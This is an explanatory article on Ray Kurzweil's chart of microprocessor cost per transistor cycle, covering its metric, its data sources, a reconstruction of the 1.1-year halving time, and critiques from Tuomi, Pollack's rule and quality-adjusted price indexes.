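# Kurzweil's Chart of Microprocessor Cost per Transistor Cycle

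## How to read the chart

The chart of microprocessor cost per transistor cycle appears on page 62 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil argues that information technology improves exponentially and predictably. The chart tracks the price of a transistor, adjusted for how fast the transistor runs, from the mid-1970s onward. Its entry on the book's website, *Microprocessor Cost per Transistor Cycle*, gives the unit as dollars per transistor per hertz ($/transistor/Hz) and describes the plot as logarithmic. Kurzweil concluded from the chart that the cost per transistor cycle halved every 1.1 years.

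A transistor is an electronic switch, and manufacturers make a chip by forming very large numbers of them on a piece of silicon. A microprocessor is the chip that carries out a computer's instructions. Timing pulses pace its work, and the number of pulses per second is its clock speed, in hertz (Hz). A processor running at one gigahertz gets a billion pulses a second. The inverse of clock speed is the cycle time, here a billionth of a second. Kurzweil's metric puts price and speed together:

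cost per transistor cycle = average transistor price ÷ clock speed = average transistor price × cycle time

The price is divided by the clock speed, so at the same price and transistor count, a faster chip has a lower cost per transistor cycle. Some accounts wrongly multiply the price by the clock speed, which would make the faster chip look more expensive.

The price in the formula is an industry-wide average. The series comes from charts by Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel. For a later version, in *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) divides the semiconductor industry's revenue for a year by the number of transistors it shipped. The average therefore covers memory and every other kind of chip, although the chart's title mentions only microprocessors. Moore adds that transistors in memory chips cost less than the average and those in microprocessors cost a bit more.

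### The logarithmic axis and the halving time

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis stand for equal multiples rather than equal amounts, so each step down might mean a tenth of the value above it. A quantity that falls by the same fraction every year traces a straight line on such a plot, and the steepness of the line gives the fraction. On an ordinary axis, the chart's data would drop steeply and then lie almost flat along the bottom, making the last twenty years unreadable.

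The halving time is how long a steadily falling quantity takes to drop by half. On the chart, it is the number of years the line takes to fall by a factor of ten, divided by 3.32, the number of halvings in a tenfold drop. A halving time of 1.1 years means a tenfold drop about every 3.7 years, or a fall of 47 percent a year.

Small differences in the halving time compound into large differences in cost. With a halving time of 1.1 years, the cost per transistor cycle falls about 545-fold in a decade. At 1.6 years it would fall only 76-fold. At exactly one year it would fall 1,024-fold, so rounding 1.1 down to "about a year" nearly doubles the calculated drop.

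The logarithmic axis also makes errors hard to see. It spans eight powers of ten, so a data point that is wrong by a factor of two is misplaced by less than 4 percent of the chart's height. Even with errors of this size, the progress of semiconductor price-performance would still look "remarkably smooth", as Kurzweil describes it, on his plots. A straight line on this kind of plot is therefore good evidence of a long-run rate but poor evidence about any particular year. Part of the line is also a forecast, because the clock speeds from 2001 to 2016 come from the chip industry's International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

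### What the unit prices

"Cost per transistor cycle" is a price for computing capacity, like the price of a power station per kilowatt. Despite the name, it is not the cost of one transistor going through one cycle. To calculate that, one would also need to know how long the processor will run, just as the cost of a kilowatt-hour depends on how long the power station runs.

By Kurzweil's figure for 2002, a dollar bought about ten million transistors, so each transistor cost about 10⁻⁷ dollars. Dividing that by an illustrative clock speed of one gigahertz, or 10⁹ hertz, gives about 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per transistor per hertz. This is what a buyer pays for the capacity to run one transistor at one cycle per second for as long as the chip lasts.

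Dividing again by the chip's working life in seconds gives the cost of a single cycle. If the chip runs continuously for three years, or about 95 million seconds, each hertz of capacity delivers 95 million cycles, and one cycle of one transistor costs about 10⁻²⁴ dollars. This figure covers only the purchase price, not electricity. A chip that sits idle three-quarters of the time costs four times as much per cycle.

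Dividing by the working life usually makes no difference to the halving time. If chips lasted three years throughout the period, it lowers the whole line by almost eight powers of ten without changing its slope. If their working life had instead lengthened from three years to six over two decades, the cost of an actual cycle would have halved about nineteen times instead of eighteen, and the halving time would be about 1.04 years instead of 1.1.

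### Moore's law and price-performance

The chart covers something broader than Moore's law, which is a claim about how many transistors fit on a chip. In 1965 the magazine *Electronics* asked Moore to forecast ten years of the chip business. As Moore recounts, he plotted the number of components per chip, from a single transistor in 1959 to about sixty components in 1965, saw that it had doubled every year, and extended the line to sixty thousand in 1975. He argued that at any given time some level of complexity makes each component cheapest, and that this level was rising fast. In 1975, with the industry close to his line, he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years. Part of the earlier gain had come from removing wasted space on the chip, and he thought little was left to remove.

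Moore observes that people came to use the name "Moore's law" for almost anything in the semiconductor industry that makes a straight line on semilog paper (graph paper with one logarithmic axis). Kurzweil's chart is an instance of Moore's law in that loose sense but not in the strict sense, because it doesn't show the number of transistors per chip.

Kurzweil wanted to measure price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. Transistor counts alone don't measure this because they leave out the chip's price and how fast its transistors switch. Cost per transistor cycle includes both. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil explains that every two years, twice as many transistors fit on a chip and they run twice as fast, so performance doubles every year.

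### Its place in the book

Chapter 2 of the book builds up to the chart in a section titled "Moore's Law and Beyond". The table lists the rates Kurzweil reports there, from slowest to fastest. DRAM is a computer's standard working memory, and MIPS (millions of instructions per second) is an older measure of processor performance.

| Series | Reported pace |
|---|---|
| Size of the smallest features on a chip, in each dimension | halves every 5.4 years |
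| Elements per square millimeter of chip | doubles every 2.7 years |
| Transistors per Intel processor | doubles every 2 years |
| Performance per processor, in MIPS | doubles every 1.8 years |
| Average transistor price | halves every 1.6 years |
| Bits of DRAM per dollar | doubles every 1.5 years |
| Cost per transistor cycle | halves every 1.1 years |
| Computing per $1,000, whole machines | doubles about every year, as of 2005 |

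The cost per transistor cycle falls because transistors get both cheaper and faster. One dollar bought a single transistor in 1968 and about ten million in 2002, and Kurzweil puts the price's halving time at 1.6 years. He writes that transistors also became about a thousand times faster over thirty years, because electrons have less distance to travel in a smaller device. That is ten doublings, or one every three years. The two gains are separate, so their rates add, and the cost per transistor cycle halves every 1.1 years or so.

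Kurzweil calls cost per transistor cycle "a more accurate overall measure of price-performance" than transistor price alone, because it takes in both speed and capacity. He is right, since a buyer in 2002 got a much faster transistor as well as a much cheaper one. He acknowledges that the metric leaves out better design at higher levels, such as the design of the microprocessor itself. Later in the chapter he says that the most appropriate measure is computational speed per unit cost, because it captures improvements like pipelining (starting one instruction before the last has finished) and caching (keeping data that the processor will soon need close at hand).

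As a rough check in the same pages, Kurzweil compares the IBM 7094 he used as a student in 1967, a multimillion-dollar computer running at a quarter of a MIPS, with his $2,000 personal computer of 2004, which ran at about 2,000 MIPS. He calculates that the cost per MIPS fell by a factor of eight million, which he counts as 24 doublings in 37 years, or one every 18.5 months. Eight million is closer to 23 doublings, which would mean one every 19 months. Either figure is considerably longer than 1.1 years. Kurzweil says that accounting for larger memory, bigger disks and better software would shorten the doubling time, but he does not calculate by how much.

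### What the chart was for

The chart is one of several dozen in the chapter meant to support what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up because each stage provides the tools for building the next. On the website Edge, he gives the example of computer design. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper and wired them with screwdrivers. Now designers choose a few high-level parameters, and software works out twelve intermediate levels of detail. Kurzweil argues in the book that this process leads to exponential growth in the capability and price-performance of information technologies. The book includes data series on memory, disk storage, DNA sequencing and internet traffic, as well as chips.

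The law allows any single technology to stop improving. Kurzweil expects each one to follow an S-curve, with slow growth, then rapid growth, then a leveling off, after which a successor takes over. The cost-per-transistor-cycle chart can support only part of this argument because it covers only the era of the integrated circuit. It can show steady improvement in one technology but not its replacement by another. The chart also is not independent evidence alongside the charts of transistor price and speed, because it combines those two trends.

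A different and much better-known chart covers the handover. In it, Kurzweil plots 49 computing machines from across the twentieth century by the instructions per second that $1,000 in constant dollars would buy. They span five technologies: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. The line rises, whereas the transistor-cycle line falls, and it bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. By his reading, price-performance took three years to double in 1900, two years at mid-century and one year by 2005. In a talk published by Stanford eCorner (2009), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson called it the most important graph in the history of the technology business. He preferred calculations per $1,000 to a count of transistors because "nobody buys transistors", a remark that applies equally well to the price of a transistor cycle. People who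 cite "Kurzweil's chart" almost always mean the 49-machine chart, and the 1.1-year figure does not come from it.

### Publication history

Kurzweil made the calculation before the book came out, in a September 2003 reply to Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher who had disputed the evidence for exponential growth in computing. He gave the same halving time at the TED conference in February 2005, in *The accelerating power of technology* (Kurzweil, 2005), and the book followed later that year. He repeated it that November at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy institute in New York, in *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology* (Kurzweil, 2005). He also included it in two lectures at a yearly workshop in Vermont. The text of the July 2005 lecture is *How We Can Manage Our Way Through the Intertwined Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2006), and the text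 of the July 2006 lecture is Kurzweil (2007).

These are repetitions of one result, so their agreement is not additional evidence for it. The accompanying example did change, with the number of transistors a dollar buys rising from ten million in 2002 to about 50 million in the 2005 lecture and 100 million in the 2006 lecture. Moore, with data running to 2004, still put the average transistor at about a hundred billionths of a dollar, or ten million to the dollar.

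In his talks, Kurzweil usually adds that counting other innovations in processor design shortens the halving time from 1.1 years to one. He does not show how he measured their contribution, but the two figures imply an extra gain of about 6 or 7 percent a year, or between 3 and 10 percent allowing for the rounding in "1.1". At 6 or 7 percent a year, pipelining, caching and all the other design work together would have taken roughly eleven years to double the amount of computing a dollar buys.

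## How to rebuild it from its sources

The chart can be rebuilt from a series of transistor prices and a series of clock speeds by dividing each year's price by that year's speed. The halving time is close to one year however the two series are combined. The extra tenth of a year in Kurzweil's figure of 1.1 years depends mainly on how much faster he assumed transistors had become.

### Step 1: the price of a transistor

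*Microprocessor Cost per Transistor Cycle* credits its prices to December 2002 reports by Intel and Dataquest, a market-research firm, which Moore used in a presentation called "Our Revolution". Moore's February 2003 talk, *No Exponential Is Forever*, shows prices with the same source and date. Its slides plot, in order, the industry's yearly revenue, the number of transistors it shipped, and the average price, all from 1968 to 2002.

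In *Keynote Transcript*, Moore says the price slide shows a fall from about a dollar to "two-tenths of a micro-buck", which is 2 × 10⁻⁷ dollars. The shipments are his estimate of how many transistors were in the world's production of all semiconductor devices.

The book's price for the same year, 10⁻⁷ dollars, is half of Moore's figure. Moore's is more likely to be right for 2002, because he later put the price at about 10⁻⁷ dollars using data that ran to 2004. That fits a price that started at 2 × 10⁻⁷ dollars in 2002 and halved about every year and a half. The book's figure looks either rounded or dated a year or two too early.

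A fall from $1 to $2 × 10⁻⁷ is a factor of five million, or 22.3 halvings in 34 years. That is one halving every 1.53 years, slightly faster than the 1.6 years Kurzweil reports. The book's lower price gives 1.46 years, which widens the gap. A likely explanation is that Kurzweil took the slope of the whole series, or of its later part, and that prices fell fastest at the beginning. Moore recalls that for part of the 1970s each year's output exceeded that of all earlier years combined, and says the pace has slowed since.

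Moore's slide has axes but no printed values, so anyone working from it has to read them off the curve for the years between 1968 and 2002. This may be unnecessary, because the index of graphs, *News & Articles*, on the book's website has a downloadable Excel spreadsheet.

### Step 2: the clock speeds

Kurzweil joined two sources end to end. The speeds for 1976 to 1999 come from *Price and Quality of Desktop and Mobile Personal Computers* (Berndt, Dulberger and Rappaport, 2000), which collected them to study how PC prices had changed. The speeds for 2001 to 2016 are the ITRS figures for the "on-chip local clock", which paces the circuits inside the chip. Neither source has a figure for 2000. The source note *Microprocessor Clock Speed*, for the book's separate clock speed chart on page 61, lists the same two sources.

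| Year | Clock speed (MHz) | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 1.35 | Average of desktop models |
| 1987 | 9.43 | Average of desktop models |
| 1999 | 414 | Average of desktop models |
| 2001 | 1,684 | Roadmap figure |
| 2002 | 2,317 | Roadmap figure |
| 2007 | 6,739 | Forecast |
| 2010 | 11,511 | Forecast |
| 2016 | 28,751 | Forecast |

The roadmap figures in the table appear in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng 2002), a set of slides by the chair of the roadmap's design group. Kahng was presenting the 2001 edition and Kurzweil cites the 2002 update, but the values seem to be the same in both. The student paper *Moore's Law* copies a clock-speed series for 1976 to 2016 from the website Our World in Data. That series matches Kahng's numbers from 2001 on and those of Berndt and colleagues before that. Kurzweil's source note cites only the roadmap's table of near-term years, which stops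 at 2007. The figures for 2010, 2013 and 2016 are in the next table, which covers the long term.

#### The jump between 1999 and 2001

The clock speed rises fourfold across the join, from 414 MHz in 1999 to 1,684 MHz in 2001. Some of that is real progress. The average desktop became 2.2 times faster between 1997 and 1999, and another gain of that size would have brought it to about 930 MHz in 2001. The remaining factor of 1.8 comes from a change in what the series measures.

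Up to 1999, the clock speed figure is an average over the desktop models on offer in the United States. Berndt and colleagues had no sales data for the later years, so the average counts every model equally, regardless of how many were sold. Their 1999 figure covers 1,247 models and excludes laptops, which averaged 326 MHz. The roadmap's figure, by contrast, describes the fastest chips, and Kahng plots how it changed under the heading of maximum chip frequency.

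The gap between average and top PC speeds was large enough to account for the rest of the jump. Berndt and colleagues wrote in July 2000 that PCs then ran at up to 1,000 MHz, 2.4 times the 1999 average. The roadmap's figure for 2001 is only 1.7 times that top speed.

#### The thin data at the start

The first clock figure, 1.35 MHz, is the average for ten machines. Seven ran at 1 MHz, one at 0.5, one at 2 and one at 4. Without the 4 MHz machine, the average would be 1.06 MHz. The average is also uneven over the next few years, dropping from 2.29 MHz in 1979 to 1.94 in 1980.

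The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time* (2025) objects to treating the 8-bit computers sold before the IBM PC of August 1981 as comparable with later ones. This is a serious problem for a price index, which has to compare whole machines, but it matters less for a record of clock speeds. A megahertz meant the same number of pulses per second in 1976 as in 1999, even if later processors do more with each pulse.

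#### Which points are forecasts

The eight clock speeds from 2003 onward, for each year from 2003 to 2007 and for 2010, 2013 and 2016, are forecasts that Kurzweil took from a 2002 roadmap. In that roadmap, clock speeds double about every three years until 2010 and about every five years after that. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* notes that actual speeds fell well short of these forecasts.

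The figures for 2001 and 2002 are not measurements of chips on sale either. The roadmap sets requirements for the industry's suppliers, and Kahng lists "requirement" versus "prediction" as one of the tensions in drawing it up. The 2002 figure was already in the 2001 edition, so it began as a forecast.

### Step 3: the division

For 2002, Moore's price and the roadmap's clock speed give:

2 × 10⁻⁷ dollars ÷ 2.317 × 10⁹ hertz = about 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ dollars per transistor per hertz

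With the book's price the answer is half that, 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Doing the same division for 1976 requires a price from the middle of Moore's curve. If the price fell steadily between the two ends, a transistor cost about 2.7 cents in 1976. Dividing by 1.35 million hertz gives about 2 × 10⁻⁸ dollars per transistor per hertz. The true value is probably somewhat lower, because prices seem to have fallen fast in the early years.

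The chart almost certainly stops in 2002, with only its last two points depending on the roadmap. The clock series runs from 1976 to 2016 and the price series from 1968 to 2002, so they overlap only from 1976 to 2002. Over those years the cost falls by a little over eight powers of ten, and the chart's vertical axis spans eight. Extending the line to 2016 would require an axis of about twelve powers of ten and fourteen more years of transistor prices, which the source note does not mention. The eight later forecasts can appear in the chart of clock speed on page 61, which needs no prices.

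### Step 4: the halving time

Suppose the price halves every h(price) years and the clock speed doubles every h(speed) years. After t years:

price = starting price × 2^(−t/h(price))

clock speed = starting speed × 2^(t/h(speed))

Dividing the first by the second subtracts the exponents, so the cost per transistor cycle is its starting value times 2^(−t × (1/h(price) + 1/h(speed))). It has halved once when t × (1/h(price) + 1/h(speed)) equals 1. Calling that time h:

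1/h = 1/h(price) + 1/h(speed)

Each fraction is a number of halvings per year, and these rates add up, unlike the halving times. A price that halves every 1.6 years contributes 0.625 halvings a year. The ten doublings in speed over 34 years average one every 3.4 years, or 0.294 a year. The total is 0.919 halvings a year, so h is 1.09 years.

In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil calculated the halving time from the total fall in cost per transistor cycle instead of from separate rates. The cost had fallen by a factor of 5 × 10⁹ in 34 years, which is about 32 halvings, or one every 1.06 years. Moore's five-millionfold fall in price accounts for most of this, and the thousandfold rise in speed for the rest. The result is slightly shorter than 1.09 years, though both round to 1.1, because the prices at the two ends of Moore's series imply a halving time of 1.53 years instead of 1.6.

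#### The years before 1976

This calculation covers the 34 years from 1968 to 2002, but the clock data the book cites begin in 1976. The first microprocessor went on sale in 1971, so there was no microprocessor speed to cite for 1968. A thousandfold rise to 2,317 MHz in 2002 would mean a starting speed of 2.3 MHz in 1968, which is faster than the average desktop computer of 1976.

Clock speed rises much faster in the cited data, from 1.35 MHz in 1976 to 2,317 MHz in 2002, a factor of about 1,700 in 26 years. Removing the factor of 1.8 that comes from the change of source leaves about 950. The thousandfold gain is therefore about right for the 26 years the clock data cover, but Kurzweil's calculation spreads it over 34 years, which gives a longer halving time than the cited data would.

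The table shows how the answer changes with different choices. Where it gives the price as a rate, it uses Kurzweil's halving time of 1.6 years.

| Years | Price | Rise in clock speed | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–2002 | Halves every 1.6 years | 1,000-fold | 1.09 |
| 1968–2002 | $1 to 2 × 10⁻⁷ (Moore) | 1,000-fold | 1.06 |
| 1968–2002 | $1 to 10⁻⁷ (the book) | 1,000-fold | 1.02 |
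| 30 years, as in the book | Halves every 1.6 years | 1,000-fold | 1.04 |
| 1976–1999, before the join | Halves every 1.6 years | 306-fold | 1.02 |
| 1976–2002, across the join | Halves every 1.6 years | 1,716-fold | 0.96 |
| 1976–2002, jump reduced by 1.8 | Halves every 1.6 years | 953-fold | 0.99 |

The choice between the two 2002 prices hardly matters. They differ by a factor of two, or one halving, and adding one halving to 32 changes the result by about 3 percent. *Extending Moore's Law*, a web page from about the same time, gives a third price, 50 million transistors to the dollar. That is a tenth of Moore's price, but using it would only lower the result of the 34-year calculation to 0.96 years.

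The start year and the join matter a little more. Using the clock data across the join shortens the halving time from 1.02 years to 0.96, and correcting for the jump reverses about half of that change. Starting from 1.06 MHz in 1976, which leaves out the one fast machine, would shorten the halving time by only about 0.01 years.

It also makes little difference whether one uses only the first and last points or fits a line through all of them. Berndt and colleagues fitted a trend to their clock speeds, including laptops, and found growth of about 27 percent a year. At that rate, speed doubles every 2.9 years and the cost per transistor cycle halves every 1.04 years. The student paper's line through the whole series to 2016 gives a doubling time of 2.4 years, the same as the end points for 1976 to 2002.

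The best estimate of the halving time from the chart's own sources, over the years it plots, is about one year. Kurzweil's figure of 1.1 years implies a slightly slower decline, and the data support only its first digit.

### Inflation

The prices are not adjusted for inflation. Dividing revenue by shipments gives a price in the dollars of the time, and the chart's source note lists no correction. Kurzweil's chart of 49 computing machines, by contrast, uses constant dollars.

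Adjusting for inflation would make the fall in cost steeper. US consumer prices rose about 5.2-fold between 1968 and 2002, so a transistor that cost $1 in 1968 cost about $5.20 in 2002 dollars. This adds 2.4 halvings to Kurzweil's 32 and shortens the halving time from 1.06 years to 0.98. From 1976 to 2002, consumer prices rose about 3.2-fold, which would shorten the table's 0.96 years to 0.91. The 1.1-year figure needs this correction before it is compared with a rate in constant dollars, such as the one-year doubling time from the 49-machine chart.

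## How to check what it measures

Kurzweil presents the cost per transistor cycle as a measure of price-performance. This works only if computing power is proportional to the number of transistors times the clock speed, so that doubling either doubles the work a computer does. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Tuomi challenged that assumption, pointing out that the work done in a clock cycle varies and that much of the growth in transistor counts was memory. The other objections below follow from the chart's sources, or from engineering and price data collected for other purposes.

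### The mismatch between price and speed

The transistor price covers memory chips as well as processors, but the clock speed is for PC processors only. Dividing the price by the clock speed therefore treats a transistor in a memory chip as if it ran at the processor's speed. Tuomi notes that the links between a processor and its external memory are about ten times slower than the connections inside the chip.

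Processor transistors also cost more than the average. In Kahng's figures for the manufacturing generation of 2001, a square centimeter of silicon holds 140 million transistors of on-chip memory but 11.6 million of logic, the circuits that do the calculating. If cost is proportional to area, a logic transistor costs about twelve times as much to make as a memory transistor. Kurzweil's line could easily be several times too low as a price for processors.

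The chart's slope is much more reliable than its price levels, because a constant percentage error in price doesn't change the halving time. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, estimated the price per transistor of Intel's processors from the company's revenue and output. The price fell 30 percent a year from 1988 to 1994, and their breakdown implies that it fell about 38 percent a year from 1994 to 2001. Over the 13 years, it halved every 1.6 years on average, the same rate Kurzweil gives for the average of all chips.

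#### Transistors that sit idle

Most transistors do not switch in every cycle. A transistor in a logic circuit switches only when its input changes, and one in a memory cell spends most of its time holding a bit. A 256-kilobyte cache with the usual six transistors per bit has about 12.6 million transistors, and reading 32 bytes from it accesses only about one cell in 8,000.

If the share of transistors at work stayed constant, the halving time would again be unaffected. The share probably fell, because designers put more and more memory on processor chips. Tuomi gives the example of Intel's Celeron. The 300 MHz version of June 1998 had 7.5 million transistors, and the 300A, released a couple of months later, had 19 million. The added transistors were cache memory. By Kurzweil's metric, the second chip has 2.5 times the capacity of the first at the same clock speed. The cache reduced the time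 the processor spent waiting for external memory, but it did not raise the chip's peak number of calculations per second.

Even a large change of this kind has a modest effect on the long-run rate. If the active share in 2002 was a quarter of its 1976 level, the cost per transistor cycle actually used would have halved about 25 times instead of 27, making the halving time 8 percent longer.

### Work per cycle

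Flamm (2021) explains in *Measuring Moore's Law* that a processor's speed depends on its clock rate and on how many instructions it completes per cycle. Kurzweil's formula includes the clock rate but not the instructions per cycle. Tuomi notes that the Intel 8088, the processor of the original IBM PC, averaged 12 cycles per instruction, whereas processors of about 2002 could execute three or more instructions per cycle. That is at least a 36-fold gain in peak work per cycle.

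Kurzweil argues that the metric understates progress, so he adjusts his estimate from 1.1 years to one. But pipelining, one of the innovations he adjusts for, raises the clock speed, so the chart already includes some of its effect.

#### A pipelining example

Suppose an instruction requires 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of switching. If the processor does all of it in one step, the clock can tick only about once every 10 nanoseconds. A designer can divide the work into five stages of 2 nanoseconds each, like stations on an assembly line. The clock can then tick almost five times as often, with five instructions in progress at once, even though the transistors switch no faster and each instruction takes at least as long to finish.

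The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in clock rate for two reasons. Each stage needs a storage circuit to hold its result, which here adds half a nanosecond. And when a program branches unexpectedly, the processor has to discard the instructions behind the branch in the pipeline, which loses more cycles when the pipeline is longer. The table assumes this happens once every ten instructions.

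| Stages | Cycle time (ns) | Clock speed (MHz) | Cycles for ten instructions | Time for ten instructions (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 95 | 10 | 105 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 400 | 14 | 35 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 667 | 19 | 28.5 |

Going from five pipeline stages to ten raises the clock speed by 67 percent but the processor's actual speed by only 23 percent. Kurzweil's chart would show a fall in cost based on the full 67 percent.

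#### How much of the clock speed is pipelining

Clock speed had been doubling with each manufacturing generation. In slides for the ITRS, Kahng estimates that a factor of 1.4 came from faster devices and another 1.4 from having fewer logic stages per cycle, so that signals pass through fewer switches between ticks. Each factor accounts for half the increase on a logarithmic scale.

If this split held for the whole period, faster transistors would contribute 0.147 halvings a year to Kurzweil's calculation instead of 0.294, and the halving time would be 1.3 years instead of 1.09. This is the largest possible correction, because it assumes that shorter stages gave users no benefit, when they gave some. Kurzweil's own adjustment shortens the halving time, from 1.1 years to one, and counts some of the pipelining twice.

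### Pollack's rule

Kurzweil reasons that twice as many transistors running twice as fast give four times the performance. Processor designers found that extra transistors improve performance much less than that. Kahng cites Pollack's rule, named after the Intel engineer Fred Pollack, that a new processor design takes up two to three times the area of the previous one when both are made with the same technology, but performs only about 50 percent better.

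Much of the added area goes into circuits that find instructions the processor can run at the same time and predict which way a program will branch. These methods have diminishing returns because many instructions have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

Under the rule, performance grows roughly as the square root of area, so 2.25 times the area gives 1.5 times the performance. Doubling the transistors therefore raises performance by a factor of about 1.4. In Kurzweil's two-year step, performance would rise 2.8-fold instead of fourfold, and it would double every 16 months instead of every year. Applied to the chart, the rule halves the contribution of cheaper transistors, and the halving time becomes about 1.6 years for someone who spends the same amount on a single processor each time.

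The 8088 and the Pentium 4 give a loose check. The 8088 had about 29,000 transistors and the Pentium 4 had 42 million, or 1,450 times as many. The square root of 1,450 is 38, close to the 36-fold gain in instructions per cycle. The match is partly luck, because the Pentium 4 also handles more data with each instruction, and its "three or more" instructions per cycle is a peak figure.

This is the most serious of the technical objections, but it does not apply to every use of transistors. Twice as many memory transistors store twice as many bits. When a job divides easily into independent parts, a buyer can get two processors instead of one bigger one and do nearly twice the work. Kurzweil was interested in this kind of computing too. In the 2006 lecture, he predicts when supercomputers will reach 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate of what a functional simulation of the brain requires.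 Cost per transistor cycle is a better measure for that purpose than for someone buying a PC in 2002.

### What buyers got for their money

Economists try to measure delivered value with quality-adjusted price indexes. A matched-model index follows the price of each chip from one period to the next and averages the changes, so it never compares a new chip directly with an old one. A hedonic index uses estimates of what buyers pay for individual features. Suppose a 100 MHz PC costs $500 more today than a similar 60 MHz PC, and the same as a 60 MHz PC did last year. The year's improvement is then worth about $500.

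The adjustment makes a large difference because buyers kept getting better chips for about the same price. In *Why Are Semiconductor Price Indexes Falling So Fast?*, Aizcorbe (2005) found that the average price of an Intel processor fell only 2.1 percent a quarter from 1993 to 1999, while a matched-model index fell 24.4 percent a quarter.

The table compares measures from several sources. Tuomi reports Grimm's index, published in 1998, and the PC prices from Berndt and colleagues. The constant-quality index is from Aizcorbe and colleagues, and Flamm reports the official index.

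| Measure | Years | Yearly fall | Halving time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimm's processor index | 1985–1996 | 35% | 1.6 |
| Constant-quality processor index | 1988–1994 | 30% | 1.9 |
| Constant-quality processor index | 1994–2001 | 63% | 0.7 |
| Official US processor index | 1995–1999 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Desktop PCs, quality-adjusted | 1976–1989 | 18% | 3.5 |
| Desktop PCs, quality-adjusted | 1989–1994 | 34% | 1.7 |
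| Desktop PCs, quality-adjusted | 1994–1999 | 41% | 1.3 |
| Cost per MIPS, mainframe to PC | 1967–2004 | 35–36% | 1.5–1.6 |

Processor prices fell more slowly than Kurzweil's rate until the mid-1990s and faster afterward. Overall, the constant-quality index halved about once a year from 1988 to 2001, which looks like good support for his figure.

The two halves of that span differ, though. From 1988 to 1994, the quality-adjusted price fell no faster than Intel's price per transistor, so the index shows no additional gain from speed. Yet clock speeds rose almost tenfold between 1986 and 1995. Combining that rise with Intel's price per transistor gives a cost per transistor cycle that halved every 1.1 to 1.2 years, while the quality-adjusted price took 1.9 years to halve.

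In the late 1990s, the index fell quickly for reasons beyond transistors and clock speed. Aizcorbe and colleagues point to on-chip cache, faster connections to the rest of the computer, and buyers who would pay more for speed as the internet and graphics-heavy programs spread. Aizcorbe also attributes about 6 points of the 24-percentage-point quarterly decline to Intel's shrinking profit margins. Without that part, the index would have halved in ten or eleven months instead of about eight.

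Benchmarks, which time a processor on a standard set of programs, avoid the problem of margins. Flamm finds that Intel's desktop processors improved by 58 percent a year on integer programs and 64 percent on math-intensive ones from 1995 to 2000. The average chip price also fell slowly, so performance per dollar doubled about every 1.2 to 1.3 years. This is probably the fairest figure to compare with Kurzweil's 1.1 years, and it comes from the period when processors improved fastest.

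The quality-adjusted price of whole PCs fell much more slowly. At the rates in the table, it fell about 1,500-fold from 1976 to 1999, while the cost per transistor cycle fell about 6.5 million-fold, based on Kurzweil's price trend and clock speeds from the same study. Some of the gap is unsurprising, since a PC's price also covers a screen, a keyboard and a case.

#### Kurzweil's replies

In his 2003 reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil objected that hedonic indexes are a weak measure of progress. Tuomi's own article supports this objection. It compares methods of measuring PC prices in the late 1990s. Some show prices rising, while others show them falling by more than 30 percent a year. Hedonic models also tend to fail when computers gain new components, because the new feature has no earlier price. These are good reasons to distrust any single index, but they don't establish that the true halving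 time was 1.1 years.

Kurzweil's comparison of the IBM 7094 with his 2004 PC doesn't require an index. It gives a halving time of about 18.5 months. To shorten that to 1.1 years, the improvements that MIPS don't measure would have to contribute a further factor of about 1,700.

Larger memory cannot account for much of that. The 7094 had at most about 150 kilobytes. A PC with 512 megabytes, common in 2004, had about 3,500 times as much memory but was 8,000 times as fast. Memory per dollar therefore improved less than speed per dollar, and averaging the two would lengthen the halving time slightly. Multiplying them would be a mistake, because a computer with twice the speed and twice the memory does not do four times the work.

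Better software is a stronger reply, but its effect is hard to quantify. Tuomi credits improved compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, with much of the gain in processing power. He also quotes Moore's complaint that many tasks took longer on a 196 MHz Pentium running Windows 95 than they had on a 60 MHz 486 running Windows 3.1.

### The dispute with Tuomi

Tuomi was criticizing the wider belief that computing improves exponentially at a steady pace, and in particular the popular version of Moore's law with a doubling every 18 months. He was not criticizing this chart, since Kurzweil only produced the calculation in reply. The LessWrong essay *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* also makes a broader criticism. Its author suspects Kurzweil of cherry-picking the technologies in the book's second chapter.

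Tuomi's case rests on how irregular the record is. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 appeared, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. MIPS ratings stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982. Grimm's processor index fell 12 percent in 1988 and 66 percent in 1995. Prices would take more than five years to halve at the 1988 rate and less than eight months at the 1995 rate. Tuomi concluded that Moore's law "never was valid".

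Kurzweil answered with the long-run total, a five-billionfold fall in cost over 34 years. In the 2006 lecture, he compares technology to a gas, in which each molecule moves at random but the whole follows precise laws. The analogy is weak because a gas has vast numbers of molecules, while the chip industry has a few large firms that plan together. Flamm describes how the industry used a roadmap to coordinate the arrival of new manufacturing technology, and this coordination is a simpler explanation for steady progress.

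Kurzweil's argument about exponential growth is stronger than Tuomi's. Tuomi's curve for transistor counts misses the Pentium II by about 70 percent, an error that would barely show on Kurzweil's logarithmic axis. Growth at a varying rate can still average out to an exponential over decades. But Tuomi's evidence is a good reason not to use a decades-long average to predict the next five years.

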